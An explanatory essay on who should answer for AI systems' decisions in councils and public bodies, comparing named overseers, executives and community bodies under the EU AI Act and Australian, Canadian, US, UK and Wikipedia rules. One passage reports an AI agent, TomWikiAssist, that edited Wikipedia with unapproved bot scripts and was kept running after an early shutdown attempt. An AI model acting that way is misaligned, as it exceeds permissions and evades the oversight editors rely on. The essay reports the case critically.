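# Who answers for an AI system's decisions in community governance: a named person, an executive or a community body

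## What it means to answer for an AI system's decision

Community governance means making and applying rules for people who share a place or a membership. A town council does this when it allocates social housing, and an online community does it when it moderates its own members. Police forces and housing associations do it too. These bodies now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems in decisions about the people they serve, and when such a decision turns out wrong, somebody has to answer for it. People disagree about whether that should be a named person who watches the system, the executive who runs the organisation, or a body that speaks for the community.

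Many current uses of AI are clerical. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) report in *Fault Lines* that some British councils run chatbots and automated call centres for residents' enquiries, and that council staff write up meetings with automatic minute-takers and Microsoft's Copilot assistant. They interviewed 17 people who govern or use AI in the British public sector. They also cite a 2025 report by the Local Government Association, which represents councils, that put the share of UK councils using or exploring generative AI at 95%.

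Other uses are more closely tied to decisions about individual people. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) discusses a machine-learning system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that turns administrative records into risk scores to support child-welfare screening. The US National Academies' *Strategies for Integrating AI into State and Local Government Decision Making* (2025) lists property-tax assessment and emergency response among the older uses, and a commercial tool for police reports among the newer ones. Clerical uses can also affect decisions. An interviewee quoted by Lyu and colleagues described a social worker who had Copilot summarise an assessment and found that the summary contained something completely different. If she had not read it, the client might have received the wrong care plan.

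### An invented case

In an invented example, a town council has far more applicants for social housing than homes. It buys an AI system that reads each application and its supporting documents, scores the household's need, and ranks 400 applications a week. A housing officer confirms the list every Friday, and homes go to the households near the top. One applicant couple lives with two children in a single damp room. The system misreads a hospital letter about the younger child's lungs and scores the family's medical need as zero. It ranks the family near the bottom, and nobody notices the mistake for five months.

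### An actor, a forum and something at stake

People use "accountability" for almost anything good in government, from openness to courtesy. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens complained that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposed a narrower meaning, which much of the later writing on algorithms has adopted: a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an official or an organisation, and the forum can be a parliament, court, audit office, superior or journalist.

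In the housing case, the actor might be the council's director of housing and the forum a committee of elected councillors. The director tells the committee what the system did and why the council relied on it. The councillors question her, and they may conclude that she should have tested the system on scanned letters before she used it on real families. She may then face consequences. Bovens treats that possibility as essential, because without it the director is only volunteering information. He defines consequences broadly, to include a fine, a forced resignation, bad publicity or a forum's veto over the next decision.

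In Bovens's account, the forum need not impose the consequence itself. An ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public bodies, usually cannot enforce anything but can expose mismanagement. Parliament can then press the minister, who presses the agency. This matters for community bodies because one with no power to decide could still serve as a forum if someone with that power listens to it.

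His definition also excludes transparency and participation, which councils like to offer in place of accountability. If the council publishes its scoring rules on a website, a forum has better material to work with, but nobody has yet had to appear before one. Residents who help choose the scoring rules before the council buys the system are contributing to a policy, whereas accountability, for Bovens, looks back at conduct. He was unsure whether the public panels and client groups that many agencies had begun to set up amounted to full accountability, because they often had no way to pass judgement or impose a sanction, and he left this as an empirical question.

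Bovens's definition does not settle whether the family itself belongs to the forum, so a director could satisfy a committee that never hears from the family. Two later papers on algorithmic systems try to address this gap. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) holds that being harmed by blameworthy action is almost always enough to give a person a place in the forum, with power to demand an explanation. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party, beside the actors who develop or operate a system and the regulators who act as forum, with courts often arbitrating between them.

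### Four questions about one mistake

The family's place on the list raises four questions, and each may lead to a different person.

The question of who could have stopped the error concerns human oversight, which means watching an AI system in use with the power to correct, override or stop it. On paper the housing officer had that power every Friday. The EU AI Act requires such an overseer for some systems. Oversight is a form of control, which Bovens distinguishes from accountability. Control covers every means of directing conduct, including orders and budgets, while accountability works only through explanation to a forum. An officer can therefore oversee a system for years without explaining herself to anyone outside the building, while a director who has never looked at its rankings answers for it to the councillors.

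Accountability in the strict sense concerns who must explain the error, which depends on who has an obligation to which forum. The person with that obligation may not know what happened.

Answering for a decision can mean having to repair the harm it caused. Here, that means moving the family up the list, finding them a home and perhaps compensating them for five months in a damp room. Where the law requires this, the responsible party is liable, meaning it has a legal duty to pay, repair the harm or be punished. A party can be liable without ever explaining the decision. For example, the council as a legal body may owe the family money while the director gives the explanation, and the council may then recover the money from the supplier under their contract.

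Answering for an AI system's decision can mean losing a post over it. The officer's manager can dismiss her, the councillors can remove the chief executive, and the voters can remove the councillors. Nobody in the town can vote out the supplier's engineers, but the council can let the supplier's contract lapse.

Causal responsibility differs from all of these. On the usual test, a person is causally responsible for an outcome if it would not have happened without something that person did or failed to do. The clerk who scanned the hospital letter at a slant may meet that test, though few people would make her answer for the family's five months. Still, an inquiry has to begin with causes. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who counts establishing the facts and assigning causality as part of accountability, alongside judging and sanctioning.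 Establishing the facts and causes can be the hard part with an AI system, because somebody has to find out why the score was zero.

### Many hands

Organisations had trouble assigning responsibility long before they had computers. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Dennis Thompson (1980) gave this difficulty its usual name, the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it becomes hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it.

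Many people contributed to the decision in the housing case. Councillors adopted an allocation policy some years ago, and a few of them have since left. A manager translated the policy into numerical weights. A procurement team chose the supplier, whose engineers decided how the system should treat a document it could not read. The clerk scanned the letter and the officer confirmed the list. An AI system adds people to such a process and changes who exercises discretion. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a paper on the Canadian government's register of AI systems, draws on earlier research to argue that algorithms in public services often redistribute discretion among frontline staff, technical systems and the administrative hierarchy, and that responsibility shifts with it.

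Bovens identifies four ways a forum can decide who answers for an organisation's conduct. It can treat the organisation itself as the actor, as courts often do, and so avoid the question of which official did what. It can place all the blame on the highest official, as the British system does with ministers. It can make any one member answer for the whole organisation, which he finds hard to square with modern ideas of guilt except in small collegiate bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each official by their own contribution. Bovens considers this last approach by far the most morally adequate, but it is also the most laborious because outsiders have great difficulty working out who contributed what.

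Thompson also defends the individual approach, largely by rejecting excuses. His later essay *Designing Responsibility* (2017) considers the official who pleads that someone else would have done the same. If that excuse worked for one official, it would work for all the others, and no one would be responsible. He is just as strict about ignorance. An executive is responsible for a subordinate's mistake if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, even if she did not foresee that this subordinate would make this one. By this standard, a housing director cannot excuse herself by saying she never knew about this hospital letter if any competent director would have expected the system to misread some letters.

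Even so, Thompson concedes that the method has limits. After a large failure, one can blame everyone who erred in proportion to their fault and still not account for all the harm. He proposes that an organisation designate particular people in advance to monitor its structure and to change it, or recommend changes, where it makes failure likely. If they neglect this duty, everyone knows whom to blame, however many people contributed to the failure itself. He wants these people to be both independent and well informed, but admits that these aims conflict, because inside knowledge tends to come from colleagues and friends.

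Thompson's designated people look after the structure of an organisation and have authority over its design, or at least a voice in it. An officer who confirms 400 rankings a week and cannot change the scoring rules is in a much weaker position, so using Thompson to support putting one officer in charge of the ranking system would stretch the argument.

### The responsibility gap

The second reason why nobody may answer for a decision is the machine itself. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the principle that responsibility requires control. A person is responsible for an action only if she knows the facts around it, can decide freely, and can choose among real alternatives. For ordinary machines, the operating manual, whether written or implicit, determines who has control. If someone burns down his house with a candle that burned normally, he is responsible,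 but if the candle exploded, the manufacturer is.

Machines that learn while in use disrupt this division. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias imagines an office tower's lift system that adapts to the flow of passengers and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a good deal of money is lost. The manufacturer can say that the system had changed its own parameters since it left the factory and that nobody could have predicted this behaviour, which Matthias considers a fair defence. He uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to assume responsibility for them. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

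In a footnote, Matthias dismisses the obvious remedy of having a human expert check every output. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. If every machine could have an expert beside it, he says, nobody would need the machine. That conclusion is too hasty for a council, where a system that does the first sorting may save work even if officers check a good part of the results. Still, the more carefully officers check, the less time the council saves.

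The main reply to Matthias is that people chose to deploy the system. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, in which a commander activates an autonomous weapon that later kills the wrong person. The commander could not foresee that death, but he knew the weapon would act on its own once started and could foresee that it might make errors, so he is still open to blame. This is close to Thompson's rule about ignorance. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) make a related argument about public bodies. They argue that "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility is lost, result from decisions about the design of the technology and the institution around it, not from AI as such.

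The reply seems right that the users of a learning machine can still be to blame, but it helps less when the decision to deploy was reasonable. Suppose the council had good evidence that its system made fewer mistakes than the officers who used to rank applications by hand. Then buying it was defensible, although some family was bound to suffer from an error. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for this one, but the family still needs an explanation and a home. A council also has no single commander who decides to deploy the system. That decision passed through the policy, the procurement and the budget, so a forum that traces responsibility back to it will again find many people involved.

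*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) helps to explain why deciding who is to blame leaves other questions unanswered. It distinguishes four gaps and places Matthias's argument in only one, the gap in culpability. The second is a gap in moral accountability, where people can no longer explain their own reasons to each other, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient what lies behind a diagnosis. The third is a gap in active responsibility, where the people who design or use a system lack the awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm. The fourth is a gap in public accountability, where citizens cannot get an explanation for a public agency's decision because discretion has moved to IT experts and data analysts, often in private companies, whose work the public can hardly scrutinise.

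The last of these is the most pressing in the housing case. If the supplier fixes the system's scoring rules and changes them only in scheduled updates, the system does not learn in use, and Matthias's argument hardly applies to it. Even then, the director may be unable to tell the committee why the family scored zero, because only the supplier knows how the system treats an unreadable page.

It is easier to ensure that someone must explain an AI system's decision than to ensure that someone can be blamed for it. Whether a person deserves blame depends on what they knew and could have done, which no rule can settle beforehand, but a rule can oblige someone to explain. Before it switches the system on, the council can decide who will appear before which forum, and it can contractually require the supplier to provide the reasons for the system's decisions.

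A rule can choose who answers for an AI system more easily than it can give that person control over it. The people Lyu and colleagues interviewed about services for children with special educational needs described a "liability mismatch" between those formally responsible for overseeing AI and those with the authority or ability to act. At worst, the mismatch produces what researchers call a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame when a system fails despite having had little control over it.

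### Three places to put the duty

In the first arrangement, a named person answers for a particular AI system, oversees it and can correct or stop it. In the second, the executive, who is the elected or appointed head of the organisation or service, controls its budget and staff and answers for what its systems do. In the third, a convening body brings affected people, experts or agencies together to question and advise, but someone else makes the decision.

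A council can give roles to a named person, an executive and a community body together. The housing officer could have the power to hold back a list, the chief executive could answer to the councillors for buying the system, and a panel of tenants could question both in public. The council might remain liable throughout. Thompson recognised that remedies like this one involve more people, and that they help only if each person's job is defined more precisely.

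## The case for a named person

When the family in the housing case asks why their child's illness counted for nothing, somebody has to answer. Supporters of a named person argue that a committee cannot do this, because each member can truthfully say that they missed that meeting, raised a doubt and were outvoted, or left the technical side to the colleague from IT. A named person cannot give any of these replies. She also knows before the system starts that she will have to answer for it, which gives her a reason to keep records and to ask the supplier about unreadable pages while the council can still withdraw.

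*How AI adoption changes accountability across the organisation* (2025), an opinion piece from the London School of Innovation, makes this case for organisations in general. It accepts that broad councils help colleagues to agree, but argues that accountability usually improves when particular people own particular jobs: the business outcome, the risk from the model, the quality of the data, the response to incidents and the decision to pause the system. The piece relies on reasoning alone and cites no studies, and the school sells courses in managing AI.

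That reasoning is strongest on timing. LSI describes a recruitment team that, for convenience, lets a model rank candidates. Over time the shortlists follow the model's order and the hiring managers stop questioning it, although nobody decided to give the model that power. Similarly, a pilot can become daily practice while a senior colleague checks the outputs only informally and staff still treat it as a trial. If the organisation names an owner before launch, that person has to say when the trial is over and what checks follow.

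Naming a person early also settles arguments that would otherwise start after the harm. In the housing case, the procurement team could say that the housing department should have tested the system on scanned letters. The housing department could say that testing was IT's job, and IT could point to the supplier. With one line in the project papers, agreed before the first Friday, all of them would have known whose job it was.

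The argument requires only that each of the five jobs on LSI's list have one owner, so different people can hold them. This fits Thompson's condition that an organisation define each role precisely. But the family could then have five people to telephone, so a council that follows this advice still needs one of the five to take the call and get answers from the other four.

### Taking on a duty to answer

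The philosopher Maximilian Kiener (2025) offers a response to Matthias's argument about learning machines, which seems to be a reason not to name anyone. If nobody could have predicted what the system did, it looks unfair to make the housing director answer for it because her name is on a form. In a book on moral responsibility, Kiener defends what he calls strict moral answerability and argues that people can take on responsibility by an act of their own.

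Philosophers call this kind of ability a normative power. A person changes what she owes, or what others may do, just by communicating that she means to. Promising is the standard example. A man who promises to help a friend move house then owes the help, and the friend can hold him to it or let him off. Similarly, a director who tells the family that she will answer for what the system did to them then owes them an explanation. Other duties may follow, such as apologising, finding out how the child is, and preventing a repeat.

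The comparison with promising also gives a reason to think that such a power exists. On one account, promises bind because people have an interest in being owed things and in being able to give others that kind of claim. The family has a similar interest. If the director explains the zero score as a courtesy, she can stop whenever she likes, but if she owes them the explanation, they can insist on it or release her from it, which gives them a say in what happens after the harm. The people involved also have an interest in being able to give the family this claim, even when they did nothing wrong. Second, moral rules can be judged by whether anyone could reasonably reject them, and it is hard to see who could object to a rule that lets people bind themselves to answer for a system they helped to build or run.

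The named person undertakes to explain harm, but not to accept blame for it. In 2015 the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens made a bolder proposal, that a senior commander should accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever autonomous weapons did, as a condition of the post. But blame requires fault. If the commander took every reasonable care, it is a mistake to blame him even if he agreed to it, and if he was careless, he deserves blame whether or not he agreed. A duty to explain doesn't require fault, so a person can accept it, before or after the harm happens, even if she neither intended the harm nor could have foreseen it.

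Only someone who had some part in developing or using the system is in a position to take responsibility for the family's ranking. A stranger who announced that he took responsibility would give the family nothing and might insult them. The housing officer was closest to the result, but the supplier's engineers may have contributed more to it, and both facts affect whose undertaking would be worth most to the family.

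If nobody volunteers to answer for the system, an organisation can make doing so a condition of certain posts. That is easier to justify for a duty to explain than for exposure to blame. It brings the philosophical argument close to the administrative practice of naming an owner before launch. But it also weakens the comparison with promising, because a junior officer who must accept the role to keep her job hardly gives her word freely. The argument therefore applies better to a director than to the officer who confirms the list.

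The case for a named person may hold even if there is no responsibility gap to fill. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener rejects the idea of a gap and argues that AI brings an abundance of responsibility. If many people each bear some responsibility for the zero score, the family's problem is knowing whom to approach, and one person's undertaking to answer for the score would solve it.

### The overseer in the EU AI Act

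The European Union's AI Act gives the named person a legal role, at least for systems it classes as high-risk. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* explains that Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee how they function and ensure they are used as intended. A ranking system that showed the housing officer a finished list but hid the scores behind it would have trouble meeting that standard.

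Article 26 applies to the deployer, the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority. If the invented council were in an EU country, it would be the deployer. The second paragraph, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers to assign human oversight to natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies or councils. These people must have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

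The article does not define these four conditions, so applying them takes some guesswork. Competence presumably means the housing officer knows enough about allocation to notice a family in the wrong place. Training would cover this particular system, including its trouble with scanned letters. Authority would let her hold back Friday's list without first persuading three managers.

Support is probably the condition a busy council would neglect. If the officer spends an entire seven-and-a-half-hour Friday on 400 applications, she has about 67 seconds for each, which is too little to read the family's hospital letter and compare it with the score. How well people catch a machine's errors at all is a further question, which experimenters have studied. On this reading, a council that assigns the task but leaves the officer's other work unchanged has not met the condition.

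The council has the duty to meet all four conditions. Article 26 mentions the officer only as someone to whom the council, as deployer, gives a task. If she has no training, the council is in breach. The article imposes no duty on her and does not make her liable for the errors she misses, though national law may hold individuals responsible in other ways.

Several of the council's other duties affect her work:

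- It must follow the supplier's instructions for use and monitor how the system operates.
- Where it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.
- It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, which is just long enough to cover a mistake that nobody notices for five.
- It must tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them.
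- As a public authority, it must not use a system that is missing from the EU's database of high-risk systems.

If the council has reason to think that the system may present a risk, in the Act's sense, even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the supplier and the public authority that supervises the market, and suspend use. This duty, too, belongs to the council, so an officer who discovers that the system misreads letters needs somebody above her to act unless the council has given her the authority to suspend use. The council can give her that authority because the Commission's text leaves deployers to organise their own resources for oversight.

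The Act adds an outside check when police use a high-risk system for post-remote biometric identification in a targeted search for a suspect or a convicted person. Such a system uses recorded material to identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical traits. Even with a competent overseer inside the force, police need authorisation from a court, or from an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review, and they must request it beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. Police may never take a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the system's output.

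None of the high-risk duties applies yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force in July 2026. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, systems in listed areas such as law enforcement, employment and access to essential services must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI systems that are regulated products, or safety components of them, have until 2 August 2028. A housing-allocation system would most plausibly fall under essential services, so councils have more than a year before they must show how they interpret "authority" and "support".

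Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, appointing an overseer does not exempt a council from these duties. Arthur Cox reports the Commission's reasoning that human involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose or area of use, and so has no effect on whether the system is high-risk. The housing officer's Friday check is a condition of using the system lawfully. The Commission may revise the draft after consultation.

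### Australia's owners and officials

Australia's national government names people at two levels. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability*, which supports the government's policy on responsible use of AI, requires each agency to designate one or more accountable officials. They answer for how the agency carries out the policy and are not expected to monitor individual systems. Each use of AI within the policy's scope also needs an accountable use case owner, who must conduct an impact assessment, monitor the use and repeat the assessment when required.

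The agency keeps an internal register that records each use with its risk rating and its owner's name and email address, and it shares the register with the Digital Transformation Agency every six months. This makes early naming an administrative routine. The register is of limited use to the family, because a resident has no evident way to look up a name in it. The owner's listed duties also concern assessment and monitoring, so they don't require her to explain a particular decision to the person it affected.

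The standard also allows an agency to split the accountable official's responsibilities among several existing posts, and to divide a use case owner's accountability between the business side and the technology side. Owners may delegate their tasks. These arrangements are sensible, since few people understand both housing policy and software. But with accountability divided between business and technology, the housing department and IT would disagree about who should have tested the scanned letters, unless the agency had written down which of them had that job.

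The Digital Transformation Agency allows an agency to give the official's role to the chair of a body. A committee can then pool its members' expertise while one person answers for the result, which makes the complaint that nobody can question a committee much weaker. However, the chair may have to defend a decision she opposed if her colleagues outvote her. She would be wise to ask for a casting vote, or at least for the right to record her dissent.

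The officials also have no obvious power to halt a system. The standard lists none, although it states that officials should have "authority and influence" to drive the policy. They must notify the Digital Transformation Agency when their own agency decides to deploy a high-risk use, but according to the standard, this is not meant to prevent the deployment.

### Wikipedia's bot operators

The English-language Wikipedia has a stricter version of the named-person rule. Its volunteers run bots, programs that edit pages without further human decisions once launched. Under the bot policy, the operator remains responsible for everything the bot does and must repair any damage. The bot's user page must prominently identify the operator's account, and the operator must answer questions promptly and civilly on Wikipedia. The name can be a pseudonym, because other editors need only an account to reach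 the operator and, if necessary, impose sanctions.

An operator needs approval for her bot's task, which she first describes in a public request. The Bot Approvals Group, made up of technically experienced volunteers whom the community has approved, typically allows a short trial, during which she reviews the bot's edits and corrects its mistakes. Other editors comment, and the group then approves or declines the task. A completely new task usually needs a new request.

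The policy also limits bots to work that people can check. Bots on trial, and approved bots on all but the most urgent tasks, should run slowly enough for others to review their edits. By convention, they make no more than twenty edits a minute without explicit approval. Unsupervised bots generally may not make changes that depend on context, even spelling corrections, because nobody can anticipate every case where an apparent error is correct. By that standard, the invented council has weaker safeguards for its reading of medical letters than the encyclopedia's volunteers have for spelling.

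The operator answers for the bot, but she is not the only person who can control it. Many bots have a stop button that other editors can use, and administrators can block a bot that malfunctions. The operator remains fully responsible for her bot's edits even if she lets others switch it on and off. A council could likewise make the housing director answerable for the ranking system while letting any housing officer, or perhaps a tenants' adviser, stop Friday's list.

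The arrangement depends on operators coming forward, and in March 2026 one did not. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an account that created and edited articles until volunteers recognised the prose as machine-written. The account was run by an AI agent, a program that acts with little supervision, built on Anthropic's Claude model. Editors blocked it indefinitely for using unapproved bot scripts, Gizmodo reports. The agent had stated on its user page that it took responsibility for verifying its content. In Kiener's terms, this was an undertaking with nobody behind it, because editors could not make the software repair anything or lose standing for failing to.

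The agent also posted what it claimed was its operator's full name. Editors could not tell whether the name was right, and Wikipedia's strict rules on revealing identities made it awkward to pursue. One editor found signs in public code records that the operator had altered the program after an early attempt to shut it down, so somebody apparently had control of it. The Wikipedian wrote to a person believed to be the operator but had received no reply by the time of publication. The block had worked without the operator's help, but the operator never gave an explanation.

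A council knows who its employees are and signs a contract for the systems it buys, so it should rarely have trouble identifying who operates an AI system. It may have more trouble when a member of staff uses a chatbot on a personal account to summarise a case and tells no one.

### The officer who can stop the spending

Each English council already employs one named person whose judgement can halt much of its work. Under Section 114 of the Local Government Finance Act 1988, a council's chief finance officer must report if he thinks the year's spending is likely to exceed the money available. He must also report certain unlawful spending. Because this is a duty, an officer who sees a shortfall cannot choose to keep quiet, and can explain this to a council leader who objects.

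The Institute for Government's *Local government section 114 (bankruptcy) notices* explains that once the finance officer issues a section 114 report, the council may incur no new spending without the officer's permission, and its leadership must meet within 21 days to discuss how to bring spending back into line. The law firm DWF traces the ban to Section 115 of the same Act, which forbids new agreements that involve spending unless the officer authorises them. When Nottingham's council could not balance its budget in 2023, Local Government Lawyer identified Ross Brown, the council's corporate director of finance and resources, as the officer who wrote the report.

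These reports used to be rare. The Institute for Government counted fourteen councils that had issued them between the Act becoming law and November 2023. Two did so in 2000, and no more followed until 2018.

The finance officer has several powers and protections that Article 26 does not guarantee to an AI overseer. His report legally triggers a halt, whereas an overseer's warning leads to suspension only if the council acts on it or has given her the power to suspend the system. He must send copies to the auditor and every council member, so a manager cannot suppress the report. Section 114 does not require anyone's consent for either kind of report, though before reporting unlawful spending he must consult, so far as is practicable, the chief executive and the monitoring officer, who checks that the council acts lawfully. Section 114 also requires the council to give him the staff and other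 resources that are sufficient "in his opinion". The AI Act requires necessary support too, but Article 26 does not let the overseer decide how much is necessary.

A council could create a similar office for AI. If the housing officer reported in writing that the system was misreading medical evidence, the report would go to every councillor, freeze all new allocations based on the system's rankings, and force a meeting within three weeks. Under that rule, the family might have waited weeks instead of months, provided someone noticed the first misread letter.

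The model would need some changes. A finance officer compares two totals, while an AI overseer has to decide how many wrong rankings are too many, and colleagues may reasonably disagree with her. A freeze would also hurt the families next in line for a home, so the council would need staff who could still rank applications by hand. The finance officer's record suggests a further limit, because the power to stop new spending had not prevented the decisions that made a freeze necessary. The Institute for Government finds some degree of financial mismanagement behind every one of these notices, alongside funding cuts and rising demand.

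### Turnover, small councils and duties without power

Even a well-designed post works only while someone fills it. The housing officer may leave in the third month of the family's five, and her successor will inherit a system she did not see launched and a list that everyone else has learned to trust. Each existing model addresses this in some way. Australian agencies must tell the Digital Transformation Agency when their accountable roles change. Under Section 114, the finance officer must nominate a member of his staff to act when he is absent or ill. On Wikipedia, a bot's approval lapses if both the bot and its operator have been inactive for two years.

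Wikipedia's rule contains the best idea, which is to make a machine's permission to run depend on the presence of a person, although two years would be far too long for a housing list. A council could require the ranking system to stop on the day its owner's post falls vacant and restart only when a successor has read the logs and accepted the role. The inconvenience would give managers a reason to fill the post quickly.

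Small councils face a different difficulty, because they may employ nobody who can question a supplier's engineers. The 1988 Act allows for a similar shortage of expertise in finance. The officer's stand-in should belong to a professional body that the Act recognises, but the officer may nominate a non-member if no one on the staff belongs to one. The Digital Transformation Agency also accepts owners who lack the relevant skills, so long as they can draw on people who have them. Several small councils could share one such specialist. She would understand the software better than any local officer but know less about each town and its applicants, so each council would still need someone of its own to notice that a family was in the wrong place.

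The most serious difficulty is that a council can name a person without giving her the powers the role requires. It can put the housing officer's name in a register in an afternoon. For her to do the job, however, it must give her more than 67 seconds per application, write a right to explanations into the supplier's contract, and accept that her decision may leave homes empty for a week. If it does none of this, it has produced the "liability mismatch" that Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described, and she is likely to become a moral crumple zone. An officer in her position can seldom risk refusing the role until she has these powers, and the people who run the council control the budget, the contract and the staffing.

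## The case for an executive

The case for executive accountability is that the council's chief executive has powers the housing officer lacks, and should answer for how the council uses them. To spend five minutes on each application instead of 67 seconds, the officer would need more than 33 hours a week for a list of 400. The extra hours would fill most of a second officer's job, and she cannot hire one. The chief executive can, or can ask the councillors for the money. He can also refuse to buy the system, write a right to explanations into the supplier's contract, or switch the system off and pay staff to rank applications by hand.

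Most of the choices behind the family's zero score were made before the first Friday. Others had settled the weights, the contract and the number of staff before the officer saw a list. LSI's argument for naming an owner early therefore applies to the executive too. He also needs fewer permissions than anyone else to act on a bad answer from the supplier.

The executive can also lose his job, and replacing him can affect how the system is used. Dismissing the housing officer leaves the weights and the workload as they were, but if the councillors dismiss the chief executive, or the voters remove an elected mayor, the successor takes over the budget and the contract and has a new reason to use them differently.

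An executive works through other people, which is a reason for him to answer even for a letter he never saw. His staff spend money and refuse applications under his authority, and he takes some of the credit when they do it well. Answering for their mistakes is part of the job, as Bovens says it is for British ministers. A chief executive also accepts his post far more freely than a junior officer accepts an extra task. He owes the family an explanation whether or not he deserves blame.

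### Canada's assistant deputy ministers

Canada's federal government gives this responsibility to senior executives. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the assistant deputy minister in charge of a program is responsible for any automated decision system it uses, unless the deputy head, the department's most senior civil servant, names someone else. The directive covers systems that assist a human decision as well as those that replace one, so a list that an officer confirms every Friday would count. It binds only federal institutions, but a council could copy it.

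Before launch, the assistant deputy minister must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. She must set up tests for bias and secure the government's right to examine a supplier's software. She must also give the people affected a meaningful explanation of how and why the decision was made. At the higher levels, each client who is denied a benefit or service must receive this explanation. If such a rule had applied to the invented council, and a place near the bottom of the list had counted as a denial, the family might have learned about the zero in the first week.

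The 2023 text of the directive did not require a signature. During a later review, Government of Canada officials proposed that the assistant deputy minister sign a report to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat confirming that the system complied. The government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, instead had the assistant deputy minister approve the assessment and a summary of how the system was fair, effective and transparent, and submit the summary before launch. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to "strengthen senior-level accountability", according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Since then, the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has instructed departments to approve their assessments as well as review and update them, and the form has included a field for the responsible assistant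 deputy minister's name.

She can prevent a launch by withholding the assessment. The 2023 directive gives her no separate power to halt a running system, although whoever runs the program presumably has that power. The directive also requires more senior approval for the two highest levels, from the deputy head for Level III and from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, for Level IV.

The questionnaire therefore helps determine how senior an official must approve the system. Suppose a system scores 95 of the 169 risk points in the current tool, or 56%, which puts it at Level III. If the department's answers about safeguards earn at least 60 of a possible 75 points, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. That leaves about 81 points, or 48%, which lowers the system to Level II. Under the 2023 rules, the deputy head would then no longer have to approve it.

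An official who breaks the rules can lose their job. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Framework for the Management of Compliance* (2010) gives examples of consequences, from training and coaching through reassignment, suspension and demotion to dismissal and disqualification from public service. The 2024 draft dropped the directive's own section on consequences, but the framework covers all Treasury Board policy requirements, so officials could still face these consequences.

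These penalties apply to non-compliance rather than harm. If the assistant deputy minister completed every required step and the system still misread the child's letter, she would have broken no rule. Even if she had broken one, the framework calls for correcting honest mistakes and reserves discipline for culpable conduct. That is fair to her, but it leaves the family dependent on how good the required steps are.

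### American chief AI officers

The US government divides the work among more people. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, requires the head of every federal agency to appoint a chief AI officer. Large agencies must also convene a governance board, chaired at deputy-secretary level, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair. M-25-21 replaced a Biden-era memorandum, and Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes the new one as largely a continuation. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, still treated M-25-21 as the current guidance in 2026, so it appears to remain in force.

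The memorandum's strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before launch, assess its impact and arrange an independent review before anyone accepts the risk. They had until April 2026 to document these practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI.

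The chief AI officer must personally certify a small pilot in writing before an agency can run it outside the minimum rules. The officer can also waive a rule for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and report it to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. The officer may revoke a waiver at any time and may not delegate this responsibility to a subordinate.

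Agencies can assign the rest of the duty to much more junior officials. They must enable accountable officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to accept the risk of an AI use. The Office of Management and Budget encourages them to pick someone who answers for the program's results, which is sensible, since that person knows the harm an error can do. But in the housing case this could be the director or someone well below her, and the chief executive might never see the decision. The memorandum's main provisions on these roles set no personal penalty. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so a family could not rely on it in a complaint.

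A chief AI officer differs from a chief executive mainly in having less power over money and people. He advises the agency's head on AI investments and helps to track spending, but the head has the final say. Voters cannot remove him, and the public may not know he exists. New York City's algorithms officer had a similarly limited position. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the memorandum describes chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates", but also tasks them with mitigating the risks of higher-impact AI. Someone whose success depends on adoption may find it hard to refuse a waiver. A council that appointed such an officer would gain useful expertise, but its chief executive would still have to answer for the purchase.

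### Senior responsible owners in Britain

British government departments usually put a senior responsible owner in charge of a major project. On the largest projects, the owner signs an appointment letter that sets out the objectives, the time the job requires and the limits of the owner's authority. The owner can recommend that the department pause or end the project, but the final decision generally belongs to ministers and the accounting officer, the senior civil servant who answers to Parliament for the department's spending.

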